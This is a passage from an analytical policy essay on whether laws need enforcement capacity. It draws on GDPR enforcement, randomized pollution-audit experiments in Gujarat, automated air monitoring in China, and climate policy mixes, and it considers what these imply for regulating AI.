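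The Irish authority then sued the Board for ordering it to investigate further, and lost in January 2025. Meta's challenge to the Board's decision on Facebook was still pending when the Board published its report in 2026. Meta changed its practice only five and a half years after the complaint, and privacy campaigners dispute whether users can choose freely between consenting and paying.

### Budgets and staff

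Governments spent more on enforcement after they adopted the GDPR. In its first evaluation, in 2020, the European Commission found that authorities' combined staff had grown by 42% and their budgets by 49%. Between 2020 and 2024, budgets grew in 27 of the 28 countries covered by EDPB (2023), by between 1% in Liechtenstein and 130% in Cyprus, and shrank by 15% in Greece. The Irish authority went from 145 full-time posts to a planned 260. Even so, the vast majority of authorities told the EDPB they did not have enough resources, and 57% said they were not properly equipped for cross-border work.

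To learn how the shortage affected data protection authorities, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) interviewed 70 of their heads and officials across all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023. It published the results in 2024. An overwhelming majority said their workload had grown significantly under the GDPR. The law obliges authorities to handle every complaint, including petty and repetitive ones, and many therefore put complaints ahead of all other work. Some said they could not open their own investigations even where they saw a risk. Authorities also struggled to hire technical specialists, because private companies pay more and some countries recruit through general civil service competitions.

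FRA did not fact-check these statements, and officials have an interest in saying they need more money. But their account matches the triage that Knill and colleagues found in other overloaded agencies, and it is consistent with the Irish authority's caseload figures. According to Telecompaper's *DPC publishes annual report*, the authority received 16,160 new cases from individuals in 2025, 45% more than the year before. It concluded 11,734, an increase of only 12%.

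Data protection authorities received more money and posts under the GDPR, as supporters of passing a law before building capacity would predict. But their workload grew faster than their staff, despite the law's funding duty, and opponents of that approach can cite the backlog. FRA had already reported similar shortages in 2010 and 2014, under the previous data protection law. Newer EU laws, possibly including the AI Act, will give the same authorities more work.

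### What the counts of cases measure

Campaigners' figures on weak enforcement depend on what they chose to count. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights group, reported in *Europe's enforcement paralysis* (2021) that 98% of major cross-border cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. Ireland was the lead authority in 164 such cases by May 2021 and had sent the Board four draft decisions, according to TechCentral.ie's *Data Protection Commissioner fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases* (2021). The 98% figure is a good measure of how slowly drafts emerged in the first three years, but a poor guide to the present, since the Irish authority concluded 208 cross-border complaints in 2025 alone.

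The outcome of cases matters as well as the number completed. According to Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech says Irish association*, ICCL found that 83% of the cross-border complaints Ireland received ended in an "amicable resolution". A settlement may satisfy the person who complained while the company continues to treat millions of other users the same way.

The most quoted recent figure comes from noyb's *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* (2025), which uses the Board's statistics for 2018 to 2023 to compare the number of fines with the number of complaints and own-initiative investigations. Many complaints are unfounded, and an authority may end a valid one with an order instead of a fine, so 1.3% is not the chance that a company that breaks the law will be fined. That chance could be higher, because unfounded complaints lower the percentage, or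 much lower, because most violations probably never reach an authority.

Enforcement looks different when measured by the value of fines instead of the number of cases. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) put total fines at €7.1 billion between 2018 and January 2026, while another firm, CMS, arrived at about €6.11 billion for a slightly longer period. Both rely on published fines, and some authorities keep theirs confidential. In 2025 authorities imposed about €1.16 billion in fines, according to the EDPB's country table, and Ireland and France accounted for 88% of that total. Ireland issued four fines averaging €133 million, while Slovakia issued 542 averaging €865.

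By September 2026 the Irish authority had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies had paid barely €20 million, or less than half of one percent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). An Irish court must confirm a fine before it becomes payable, and companies can appeal first. A company that compares the cost of complying with the expected penalty will therefore treat a fine as worth less than its announced amount, because payment may be years away and a court may reduce it.

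### Staff, procedure or willingness

Too few staff, a badly designed procedure and a reluctance to act can each produce the same backlog. They need different remedies, so it matters which one is the cause.

If money were the main obstacle, authorities whose budgets grew quickly should fine more often. The table compares noyb's fine rates for the authorities at the top and bottom of its ranking with the budget growth the EDPB reported.

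| Authority | Cases ending in a fine, 2018–2023 | Budget growth, 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 6.84% | 6% |
| Bulgaria | 4.19% | 100% |
| Cyprus | 3.12% | 130% |
| Greece | 2.65% | −15% |
| Croatia | 2.54% | 33% |
| Ireland | 0.26% | 64% |
| Sweden | 0.25% | 58% |
| Finland | 0.21% | 31% |
| Poland | 0.18% | 84% |
| France | 0.10% | 39% |
| Netherlands | 0.03% | 62% |

Average growth was 51% in the five countries that fined most often and 56% in the six that fined least. noyb emphasizes the Dutch authority, whose budget rose by 62% without a significant increase in fines, and concludes that authorities have the means to act but lack the will.

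The table supports only a weaker claim, that more money does not always lead to more fines. It compares growth in budgets, not their size relative to the work, and the two periods overlap only in part. The number of fines is also a crude measure of effort. France is second from the bottom of the table, yet it imposed €487 million in fines in 2025, and one fine that worries every large company may deter more violations than hundreds of small ones.

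Staff shortages most plausibly explain the investigations that authorities never opened. The procedural duty to handle every complaint made those shortages worse, because it lets the public set an authority's priorities. Separately, the lead-authority system meant that one slow office could delay cases for the whole EU. McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* notes that differences between national procedures added to the delay. With more staff, an authority can finish its own part of a case faster, but it still has to wait for the other authorities.

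The evidence for unwillingness comes mainly from the drafts. With twice as many investigators, the Irish authority might have reached the same lenient conclusion in the Facebook case, only faster. ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases* describes a similar pattern in a WhatsApp inquiry, where the Irish authority first proposed a fine of at most €50 million and raised it to €225 million after other authorities and the Board intervened. ICCL's *EU Big Tech enforcement reaches crisis point ahead of 5-year anniversary* (2023) calculated that the Board had overruled Ireland in 67% of its decisions in such inquiries. The sample is so small that reclassifying a single decision brought the figure down from the 75% ICCL had first published.

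The Irish authority was overruled, but it may sincerely have read the law differently, and the EU courts have yet to settle several of Meta's challenges. Its motive matters little to the question of capacity, because more money would not have changed its view of the law. The result changed because a rule let other countries outvote the lead authority.

The Board issued no binding decisions in 2024 or 2025, although the number of cross-border procedures rose from 982 to 1,299 between those years, according to Mondaq. The Board sees the absence of decisions as a sign of growing consensus. Authorities may also be avoiding disputes they lack the resources to handle. Preparing one binding decision takes the equivalent of 3.5 full-time staff in the Board's secretariat about three months, and more than half of the national authorities had said they were poorly equipped for this kind of work.

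### What websites and apps did

Companies responded to the GDPR before any authority had imposed a fine under it. Most websites load software from outside vendors that place advertisements, measure traffic or connect to social media, and many of these vendors receive data about visitors. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the vendors used by more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, use of vendors fell by 15% for visitors from the EU.

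Fear of fines seems to have played a part. An earlier version of the study, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg's *Privacy & market concentration* (2020), found that websites facing larger potential penalties dropped more vendors. Websites also tended to keep the biggest vendors and drop smaller ones, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Much of the gain went to vendors owned by Google and Facebook, two of the companies whose use of data had worried the law's supporters.

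By the end of 2018 the overall fall had disappeared. One explanation is that websites had expected strict enforcement, saw little of it and returned to their earlier practices. The timing is consistent with this, since the French authority did not issue the first large fine, €50 million against Google, until January 2019. The decline also lasted longer among advertising vendors, which regulators examined most closely, as one would expect if companies respond to the risk of a penalty.

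However, the number of vendors on a site does not measure lawbreaking. A website may have removed a vendor in May because its contracts and consent forms were not ready, then restored it lawfully in the autumn, in which case the recovery would be a sign of compliance. Telling the two explanations apart would require checking whether each restored vendor had a legal ground for collecting data. The advertising result favours the first explanation but is also compatible with the second, since lawful consent is harder to arrange for advertising than for, say, a tool that displays fonts.

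In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months. They too found that connections to outside vendors fell, especially those involving personal data. But connections also fell on websites aimed at audiences outside the EU, which the GDPR does not bind. The GDPR may have led vendors and web designers to change their practices worldwide, in which case a comparison with foreign websites would understate its effect. Or something other than the GDPR may have contributed to the fall.

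The reported effect on mobile apps is larger. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave the store and halved the number of new ones in the following quarters. Using a model of how users choose apps and how developers decide to launch them, they estimated that the law cut both total app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run. The estimate of consumer benefit excludes any gains in privacy, and NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* reports that apps did become less intrusive.

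The figure of a third is probably too high, because the study had no comparison group of apps unaffected by the GDPR, and changes to Google's own store could have removed apps in the same period. An app's exit also does not show whether the law worked. The developer may have been collecting data it had no right to, or may have run a harmless app that earned too little to justify reading the new rules. An overstretched authority was never likely to pursue small developers, but a weakly enforced law can still be a large burden on cautious people. If many small developers did leave because of the GDPR, they overestimated their risk or found the rules too expensive to follow.

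These studies are evidence against the strong thesis that no law succeeds without added capacity, but they do not settle the question. Behaviour changed immediately and on a large scale, before anyone had paid a fine. Yet authorities had already received more staff by then, so the GDPR was never without support, and the clearest change on websites faded within about seven months. The text of the law and the expectation of penalties were enough to start a change. Whether they were enough to sustain it depends on which explanation for the fading is right.

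### Enforcement from outside the authorities

The GDPR lets non-profit groups complain on behalf of individuals, and noyb has done this more effectively than any other group. By noyb's own calculation, its cases led to €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in fines that authorities imposed between 2018 and 2023. Most of that came from a single €1.2 billion fine on Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Groups like noyb supply legal expertise that authorities would otherwise have to pay for. But an authority still has to decide each complaint, and noyb's complaints join the same queue as everyone else's. By the GDPR's fifth anniversary, noyb had filed more than 800 cases, and authorities had failed to decide most of them on time.

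Courts can act without a data protection authority. In 2015 and 2020, the EU's Court of Justice struck down two successive arrangements that allowed companies to send personal data to the United States, in cases that grew out of a complaint by Schrems. The rulings applied to every company that relied on those arrangements, which no single investigation could have achieved. But authorities still had to enforce them, and Ireland fined Meta over its transfers only in May 2023, almost three years after the second ruling and ten years after the original complaint.

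Collective claims let people enforce data protection law in court without going through the authority. A foundation backed by the Dutch consumers' association sued Facebook, and in March 2023 an Amsterdam court ruled that the company had unlawfully used Dutch users' data for almost a decade. The ruling was one of the broadest against Facebook, although the Dutch authority has the lowest fine rate in noyb's ranking. Since June 2023 EU law has required every member state to let approved organisations sue on behalf of groups of consumers, including over breaches of the GDPR.

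Group claims matter because individual damages are small. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 might be appropriate for a person who had lost control of data in a leak from Facebook. Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer for €100, but a million such claims would total €100 million, comparable to a large fine. Existing courts can hear these cases, so the state needs to build less new capacity. Claimants must still prove what happened to their data, and they can't demand internal documents as easily as an authority can. Group claims are therefore most practical where the breach is public or an authority has already established the facts.

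The GDPR also requires organisations to do part of the supervision themselves. Public bodies must appoint a data protection officer, and so must companies whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. The officer advises on the law, checks compliance and deals with the data protection authority. In effect, the law created a profession of officers paid for by the organisations they oversee, which may not dismiss or penalise them for doing their job.

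These officers have limited power of their own, and their influence may depend on outside enforcement. When noyb surveyed data protection professionals, 67.4% said that a fine against their own company would push its decision-makers towards compliance, and 61.5% said the same of fines against other organisations. The respondents are not neutral, because each fine raises their standing. But if they are roughly right, officers and fines complement each other, because each fine gives more influence to thousands of officers in companies that no authority will ever inspect.

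### The 2025 regulation on procedure

The EU has since tried to repair the cross-border system. It adopted Regulation 2025/2518 on 26 November 2025, and the rules will apply from 2 April 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025). They set the same conditions for accepting a complaint in every country, give both sides a right to be heard on provisional findings, and provide a shorter route for settling straightforward complaints.

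The most important change is a deadline for the lead authority's investigation, which previously had none. Eubelius' *New European GDPR procedural rules for cross-border cases on the way* reports that, under the political agreement on the text, the authority must finish within 12 months in simple cases and 15 months in others, with up to 12 more if the case is complex. Ireland took 40 months to produce its draft decision on Facebook's advertising, so even the longest limit of 27 months would have saved about a year.

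The regulation addresses procedure but still leaves funding to national governments. Its deadlines should help if cases took years because authorities followed incompatible rules or had no reason to hurry. But if nobody was free to work on the cases, an authority can meet the deadline only by taking staff from other work or investigating less thoroughly. Austria's authority already has six months to decide a complaint, yet noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU* describes waits of three years even for an unlawful cookie banner. The authority's budget had more than doubled between 2020 and 2024, so neither a deadline nor a larger budget has been enough there.

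Deadlines do even less to overcome reluctance to enforce, since an authority can produce a lenient draft on time. The Board's power to overrule such drafts remains the main check on them. In September 2026 the Board also adopted guidelines on how authorities should use fines in relation to their other powers, which may narrow the gap between countries that fine readily and those that rarely do. The first useful evidence will come after April 2027, when researchers can compare authorities that face the same deadlines with very different numbers of staff.

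## Pollution control: experiments with inspectors, auditors and monitors

Data protection authorities differ in many ways besides their budgets, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of extra staff. Experiments in pollution control provide clearer evidence. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists and the state's environmental regulator ran two experiments between 2009 and 2011. They randomly chose which factories received extra inspections and which received a new kind of auditor. The legal limits, regulator and penalties were the same for every factory, so a large difference afterwards probably came from the added support.

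The regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, oversees about 20,000 plants. It can order a plant to close and have its water and electricity cut off, and it uses these powers. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that about a tenth of the plants in the auditor experiment had lost a utility connection in the previous year. Yet Gujarat had India's two most polluted industrial clusters and three of its five most polluted rivers. The board had legal authority and some willingness to use it, but it seemed to lack staff and reliable information.

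### Twice as many inspections

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an inspection experiment with 960 plants. In 2008 the plants averaged about 1.2 visits each, and roughly 40% received fewer than the rules prescribed. The researchers left half the plants under the normal routine and doubled the rate of inspection at the other half, choosing which plants got the extra inspections at random rather than leaving the choice to officials.

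In a final survey, which Duflo and colleagues report in a supplement to the study, about 60% of pollution readings at normally inspected plants were within the limit. The extra visits raised that share by about 2.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and average pollution barely changed.

The officials who decided on penalties did not know which inspections belonged to the experiment, and the records suggest that they treated those inspections like the others, so they did not simply ignore the extra reports. Shortly before the final survey, the researchers sent some plants a letter reminding them of their legal duties. The letter had no significant effect, so ignorance of the law does not explain the result either.

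The better explanation is that the board was already targeting the worst polluters. Half of the plants received less than one visit a year, while those the board expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Suppose that 10 plants out of 100 are extreme polluters and that officials know enough to aim half of their 100 inspections at them. Doubling the number of inspections by adding 100 at random would send only 10 more to those plants, raising their total by 20%, from 50 to 60.

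The remaining 90 extra visits go to plants that would probably only receive a letter if caught, so doubling their chance of detection changes little. When the board responded to a reading less than one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases. It did so in more than 70% of cases when the reading was above ten times the limit.

The experiment added inspections but also took away officials' freedom to choose which plants to inspect, so its results do not show that inspectors are useless. To separate the effects of the two changes, Duflo and colleagues modelled how the board picks its targets. In their simulations, inspections that the board chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Adding inspectors and letting the board decide where to send them would therefore probably have cut pollution more than the experiment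 did. The model also implies that the board had poor information about plants and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

This matters for a new AI authority, which will have few past cases to learn from. If it cannot tell which employers are likely to use a biased hiring program, its first inspections will be close to random, and doubling their number may achieve little. Complaints, a public register or whistleblower reports would make each inspector more useful.

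### Auditors that plants could not choose

Gujarat had tried to get better information from private auditors. In 1996 its High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. For each audit, an auditor visits the plant three times, samples water and air, and reports to the board. The rules were strict on paper. The board could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

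But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for work that would have cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements. The board thought the reports too unreliable to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry then asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the board was not acting on them, but lost the case.

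Duflo and colleagues and the board tested a different arrangement at about half of 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants at the same points. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

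Near the end of the experiment, the same colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported only 7% of these plants above the limit for suspended particles, but the checks found 59% above it. Most of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, which would suggest compliance without looking too good. The table shows the share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

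| | Auditors' reports | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose their auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully where the plant had not hired them, so the improvement came from the auditors' incentives.

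About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants with assigned auditors was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest fifth of plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Judging the reform only by the compliance rate would have missed its main benefit, because a plant that cuts its pollution from twelve times the limit to six is still breaking the law.

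The size of this benefit is uncertain. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves the estimated effect, to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues defend the uncapped figure because these plants had records of violations and other samples from them were also high.

Honest audits reduced pollution because they exposed the worst polluters, for which the board already reserved its harshest sanctions. A plant at ten times the limit could no longer buy a report that put it just below, so its expected penalty rose. Extra inspections did not reduce pollution because they were random and mostly reached plants that faced a mild sanction at worst. Honest audits would have had far less effect if the board had never closed plants down.

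The four changes probably depended on one another. With higher pay alone, an auditor could have kept the money or passed some of it back to the plant, and with checks alone, auditors would still have profited from a reputation for leniency. Duflo and colleagues call the changes complementary for these reasons, but the experiment cannot show this because, apart from the delayed bonus, plants had either all of the changes or none. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution when the bonus began, which suggests that it had an effect of its own. Evidence from Buenos Aires hospitals also suggests that pay and monitoring interact, since higher wages there reduced corruption in purchasing only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

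The 1996 audit rule shows how a law can fail without support. It set a clear duty, carried a severe penalty and had private auditors to do the measuring, yet for more than a decade it produced data that nobody trusted. The support it needed was fairly cheap. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that it cost plants, auditors and the regulator about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. These estimates rest on strong assumptions and leave out part of what plants spent on cleaning up.

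J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* (updated in 2022) reports that Gujarat began assigning auditors to plants at random across the state in 2015. Software now makes the matches, so officials cannot send a friendly auditor to a factory they favour. It is unclear whether the gains will last, because the experiment covered only two years and checkers might eventually collude with the auditors they check. Anyone who designs a market for private AI auditors will also have to decide who selects and pays them.

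### Automatic monitors in China and Gujarat

Officials can also falsify figures. Until about 2012, Chinese cities reported their own air quality to the central government, which judged them partly on the results. The central government then built a national network of about 1,500 automatic stations whose readings did not pass through local officials.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the fact that cities automated their pollution monitoring on different days. Actual air quality should not change suddenly on the day a city automates, so a sudden change in the reported figure suggests earlier misreporting. Across 654 before-and-after comparisons, reported concentrations of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. If the automatic readings are right, a city that used to report 100 units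 really had 135, so its reports had left out about a quarter of its pollution.

The false figures affected residents as well as the central government. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after automation, which suggests that people had been protecting themselves too little. In an earlier version of the study, Greenstone and colleagues found that under-reporting was worse in poorer cities and in more polluted ones, so self-reported data were least reliable in the places that most needed attention. A law that relies on AI companies to report their own incidents could have the same weakness, because companies with more to hide may be less likely to report.

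Installing pollution meters only changes who can misreport and how. *Strategic Capture Of Monitors*, a newer study of pollution control in China, traces how a monitoring reform led through procurement to renewed under-reporting, with collusive ties forming in the process. The people who buy, place and maintain the meters can become the next weak point in monitoring.

Accurate readings also do little to cut pollution unless factories face consequences based on them. In Surat, 344 factories that burned solid fuel had already begun to install devices that send live emissions readings to the regulator. Officials then randomly assigned half of the factories to a market for emission permits. J-PAL reports that these factories cut their emissions by 20–30% relative to the rest. Both groups had the devices, so the additional cut came from charging for pollution. The devices were still necessary because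 officials cannot charge factories for unmeasured emissions.

### India's air rules and river plan

India's experience with air and water pollution comes closest here to testing whether a law needs a capable state. The same central and state boards were responsible for enforcing both the air and the water rules. *Environmental Regulations, Air and Water Pollution, and Infant Mortality in India* (Greenstone and Hanna, 2014) compares cities that adopted each policy with those that had not yet done so, using 1986–2007 data on air in about 140 cities and water in 424.

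| Policy | What it required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Catalytic converters | A device on new petrol cars, in 4 cities from 1995 and 45 more from 1998 | After five years, 19% less particulate matter and 69% less sulphur dioxide |
| Supreme Court action plans | A local package of measures in 17 badly polluted cities | Less nitrogen dioxide, but no change in the other two pollutants |
| National River Conservation Plan | Mainly sewage treatment, in 164 cities on 35 rivers | No improvement on any of three measures of water quality |

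Cities did not adopt these policies at random, so the evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. Greenstone and Hanna allowed for earlier trends and searched the data for the year in which the trend in each pollutant changed most sharply. For particulate matter, this was two years after the converter rule took effect, which is consistent with the rule being the cause. For sulphur dioxide, it was a year before the rule took effect, so the 69% figure is less reliable.

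Greenstone and Hanna cautiously attribute the difference between air and water to public demand. Families who could afford it bought bottled water, but no one could avoid dirty air entirely by spending money. *The Times of India* mentioned air pollution three times as often as water pollution. Citizens took air pollution to the Supreme Court, which ordered action and followed up on its orders. The river plan had no comparable advocate. Several agencies shared responsibility for it, it had no dedicated funding, and the rules on who should pay changed three times between 1985 and 2001. By March 2009, 152 of 165 towns had approval for sewage treatment, but only 82 had started building.

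On this account, the air rules succeeded because they had political backing, the one kind of capacity the boards could not supply themselves. The statistical support for this is weak. The converter rule seemed to work better in cities with higher literacy or more newspaper coverage in five of six comparisons, but only one of these differences was statistically significant.

This explanation does not account for why the converter rule had a larger effect than the action plans, since the public liked it less and the Supreme Court stood behind both. The amount of work each policy created may explain the difference better. Officials enforced the converter rule by refusing to register new cars without the device, which took one simple check at an office every owner had to visit anyway. Some drivers later removed the device, and unleaded petrol, which converters need, was not reliably available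 until 2000. Even so, the rule appears to have worked. An action plan could involve new fuels, bypass roads and limits on industry, while the river plan required hundreds of construction projects and staff to run them for decades.

That pattern supports the conditional thesis. An AI law could copy this use of the registration office by attaching its duty to a step that companies must already take, such as bidding for a public contract or seeking approval for a medical device.

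### Fines that deter other companies

Fining one company can also deter others. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied water pollution by pulp and paper mills in the United States. They estimated that one additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. The effect on other mills in the state was almost as strong as on the fined mill. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

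Shimshack and Ward attribute this to the regulator's reputation. Mill managers cannot observe how strict the regulator is, so they learn from fines against neighbouring mills. Judging an agency only by the companies it has fined therefore underestimates what its staff achieve. The violations in such data come largely from mills' own discharge reports, so it is possible that fines made mills less candid instead of cleaner. The effect may also be weaker for AI companies, whose managers may not see a fine for one kind of product as a warning about another.

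Since 2025 the United States has reduced its environmental enforcement. In March 2025 the enforcement office of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told staff that, with narrow exceptions, their actions should not shut down any stage of energy production. In July the EPA announced cuts that would leave it with 12,448 employees, 23% fewer than the 16,155 it had in January. The Environmental Integrity Project, a campaign group, counted 16 civil lawsuits that the Justice Department filed on the EPA's behalf in the first year of President Trump's second term, 76% fewer than in President Biden's first year.

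These numbers measure what officials did and provide little evidence of the causes or the effect on pollution. The EPA lost staff and received new instructions at about the same time, so the fall in lawsuits could reflect less capacity, less willingness or both. Lawsuits fell much faster than the number of employees, which suggests that staffing was not the only reason. But the cuts may have been uneven, and losing a few experienced lawyers can stop many cases.

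A fall in recorded violations would not be good news either, since fewer inspections find fewer violations. The best evidence on the effects will come from instruments that keep measuring when inspectors stay away, such as air quality stations and meters on chimneys. State agencies, which do much of the work of enforcing federal pollution law, may make up for some of the decline.

The Gujarat results imply that the damage from cutting inspections depends on which ones are cut. A regulator can drop routine visits to clean plants with little harm, but not visits to the worst polluters. Shimshack and Ward's results imply that a long absence of fines would weaken compliance even at mills that the EPA would never have sued. Compliance could take time to weaken, because companies are slow to learn that a regulator has changed, and equipment they have already installed keeps working for years.

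### Where the comparison with AI fails

The Gujarat reform depended on a measurement that two people could take separately. Auditors and checkers used the same technology and procedures at the same outlet, so a large gap between their readings was evidence of a bad audit. To calculate bonuses, the researchers subtracted the checker's reading from the auditor's for each pollutant and divided the result by the normal spread of readings. Auditors whose average was close to zero received the highest pay.

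Many AI harms have no agreed unit of measurement. Definitions of fairness conflict, for example, so an auditor and a spot checker could both test a hiring program honestly and get different results. A bonus for accuracy would then reward whichever auditor happened to share the checker's definition.

A legislature can partly solve this by prescribing the measure. If the law requires selection rates for named groups, a second tester with the same records should get the same answer, and Gujarat's method becomes usable. Hiring discrimination is therefore more like pollution than it first appears. The comparison is much weaker for loss of control over an advanced model. Developers can test whether a model has dangerous abilities, but nobody can measure the chance of a disaster the way a chemist measures the concentration of ammonia in waste water.

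Prescribing a measure also creates the risk, in pollution control as in AI, that companies will improve the number without reducing the harm. Greenstone and Hanna estimated that infant mortality fell by 0.64 deaths per 1,000 births after the converter rule, but the figure was too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. Still, decades of medical research connect airborne particles to illness. The link between a score on an AI safety test and harm in the world is usually much less certain.

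In Gujarat, the typical check took place ten days after the audit, when the plant was still much the same. An AI developer can change a model in that time, so a checker needs access to the exact version the auditor tested. Auditors in Gujarat also arranged their visits in advance, which gave plants a chance to run their filters properly that day. An AI company can likewise prepare a system for an announced test.

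AI is in one respect easier to check than a factory, because a tester with access to a program can run thousands of cases from a desk and repeat them exactly, without travelling to a site or paying a laboratory. But the law must give the tester that access, whereas anyone with an instrument can test river water and city air.

The number of companies also limits which findings apply to AI. Gujarat's regulator had to choose which of thousands of plants to inspect, but a regulator of the most advanced models can examine every developer, so the finding about random and targeted inspections hardly applies. The finding about who pays the auditor may apply more strongly, because an auditor with only five possible clients has more to lose by offending one.

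## Climate policy: do combinations outperform single measures?

Researchers cannot assign carbon taxes to countries at random, as they did with extra support for factories in Gujarat, but they can look for patterns in what happened after governments adopted many different combinations of climate policies. *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues, 2024) examines about 1,500 policies that 41 countries adopted or substantially tightened between 1998 and 2022. About 70% of the successes it identifies involved two or more policies, which seems to support the view that a law needs other supporting instruments.

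### A search for sudden falls

Stechemesser and colleagues first looked for lasting changes in emissions, whereas most evaluations start with a policy and measure what happened to emissions afterwards. For each country, they modelled carbon dioxide from buildings, electricity, industry and transport, using economic output, population, weather and the country's own trend. The model allowed for a lasting jump or drop in any country in any year, which gave several hundred possible steps in each sector. An algorithm kept only the steps that the data clearly supported. Other countries served as a control group to estimate how emissions would have moved without each step.

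Each step that survived, which they call a break, marks an abrupt, lasting fall in emissions compared with similar countries. They looked for policies only after identifying the breaks, listing every measure the country had adopted or tightened within about two years of each one. They found 69 breaks, with an average fall of 19.4%, and matched 63 of them to at least one policy.

| Sector | Breaks | Average fall | Matched breaks with two or more policies |
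|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 24 | 22.7% | 60% |
| Transport | 19 | 12.6% | 94% |
| Industry | 16 | 18.4% | 54% |
| Electricity | 10 | 26.0% | 67% |

### Each instrument alone and in combination

Stechemesser and colleagues also compared the average fall in emissions when an instrument appeared alone with the average when it appeared in a mix. In most cases, the fall was larger in a mix. Bans and phase-outs in the buildings sector, such as bans on fossil-fuel heating, coincided with a fall of about 32% in a mix and 13% alone. Energy labels and cuts to fossil fuel subsidies never coincided with a large fall on their own. Taxation, which here includes emissions trading, was the exception. In every sector, its effect alone was nearly as large as its effect in a mix, or larger.

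The most successful types of policy also differed between richer and poorer countries. The percentages below are shares of the successful interventions in each sector and country group.

| Sector | Developed economies | Developing economies |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Pricing with subsidies 33%, pricing alone 20% | Regulation alone 33%, and in two different mixes 33% each |
| Electricity | Regulation alone 33%, subsidies never alone | Subsidies alone 67% |
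| Industry | Pricing alone 43% | Pricing in mixes 50% |
| Buildings | Many types, with subsidies slightly ahead | Many types, with regulation slightly ahead |

Some of these percentages describe very few cases. The 67% for the electricity sector in developing economies is two successes out of three. The two tables also define a mix differently, since two taxes adopted together count as a mix in the first but as "pricing alone" in the second. This is why 94% of transport successes can involve a mix even though a fifth of those in developed economies involve only pricing. The 70% figure therefore includes cases where a government used the same kind of instrument twice.

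### British electricity in 2015 and 2016

Emissions from British power stations fell sharply in both 2015 and 2016. Britain had introduced a carbon price floor in mid-2013, setting a minimum price for power producers' carbon emissions, and earlier studies gave the floor most of the credit. But Stechemesser and colleagues point out that Britain was also supporting renewable power through quotas, guaranteed prices and auctions. It had also tightened its air pollution standards and announced a phase-out of coal power.

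These measures could well have reinforced one another. A carbon price makes coal more expensive to burn, stricter pollution standards make an old plant more expensive to keep open, and a planned phase-out removes the reason to invest in it. Support for renewables helps replace the lost power. The OECD, whose policy database the study used, credits the whole mix with the result. However, Britain had all these measures in place within a few years, so its experience shows only their combined effect, and emissions might have fallen almost as far with the price floor alone.

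INET Oxford's *Our climate policy explorer shows which climate policies have succeeded* reports no comparable break in any other British sector. The same government ran policy in every sector, so its general capacity cannot explain the difference. A likelier reason, which fits the conditional thesis, is that electricity comes from a fairly small number of companies that respond to prices, while heating and driving depend on millions of households.

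### What the matches can prove

A policy adopted shortly before a fall in emissions did not necessarily cause it. Counting two years on either side of a sudden fall gives a window of about five years. If governments had spread 1,500 policies evenly over 41 countries, four sectors and 25 years, the average window would contain 1.8 of them. With random timing, about 84% of windows would contain at least one policy, and about 65% of those would contain two or more. The study's figures, 91% and 70%, are not much higher. The calculation is rough because governments tend to adopt policies in clusters, but it means that most sudden falls would have had two or more policies nearby, whatever caused them. The case for the British price floor is stronger because separate studies also found that it reduced emissions.

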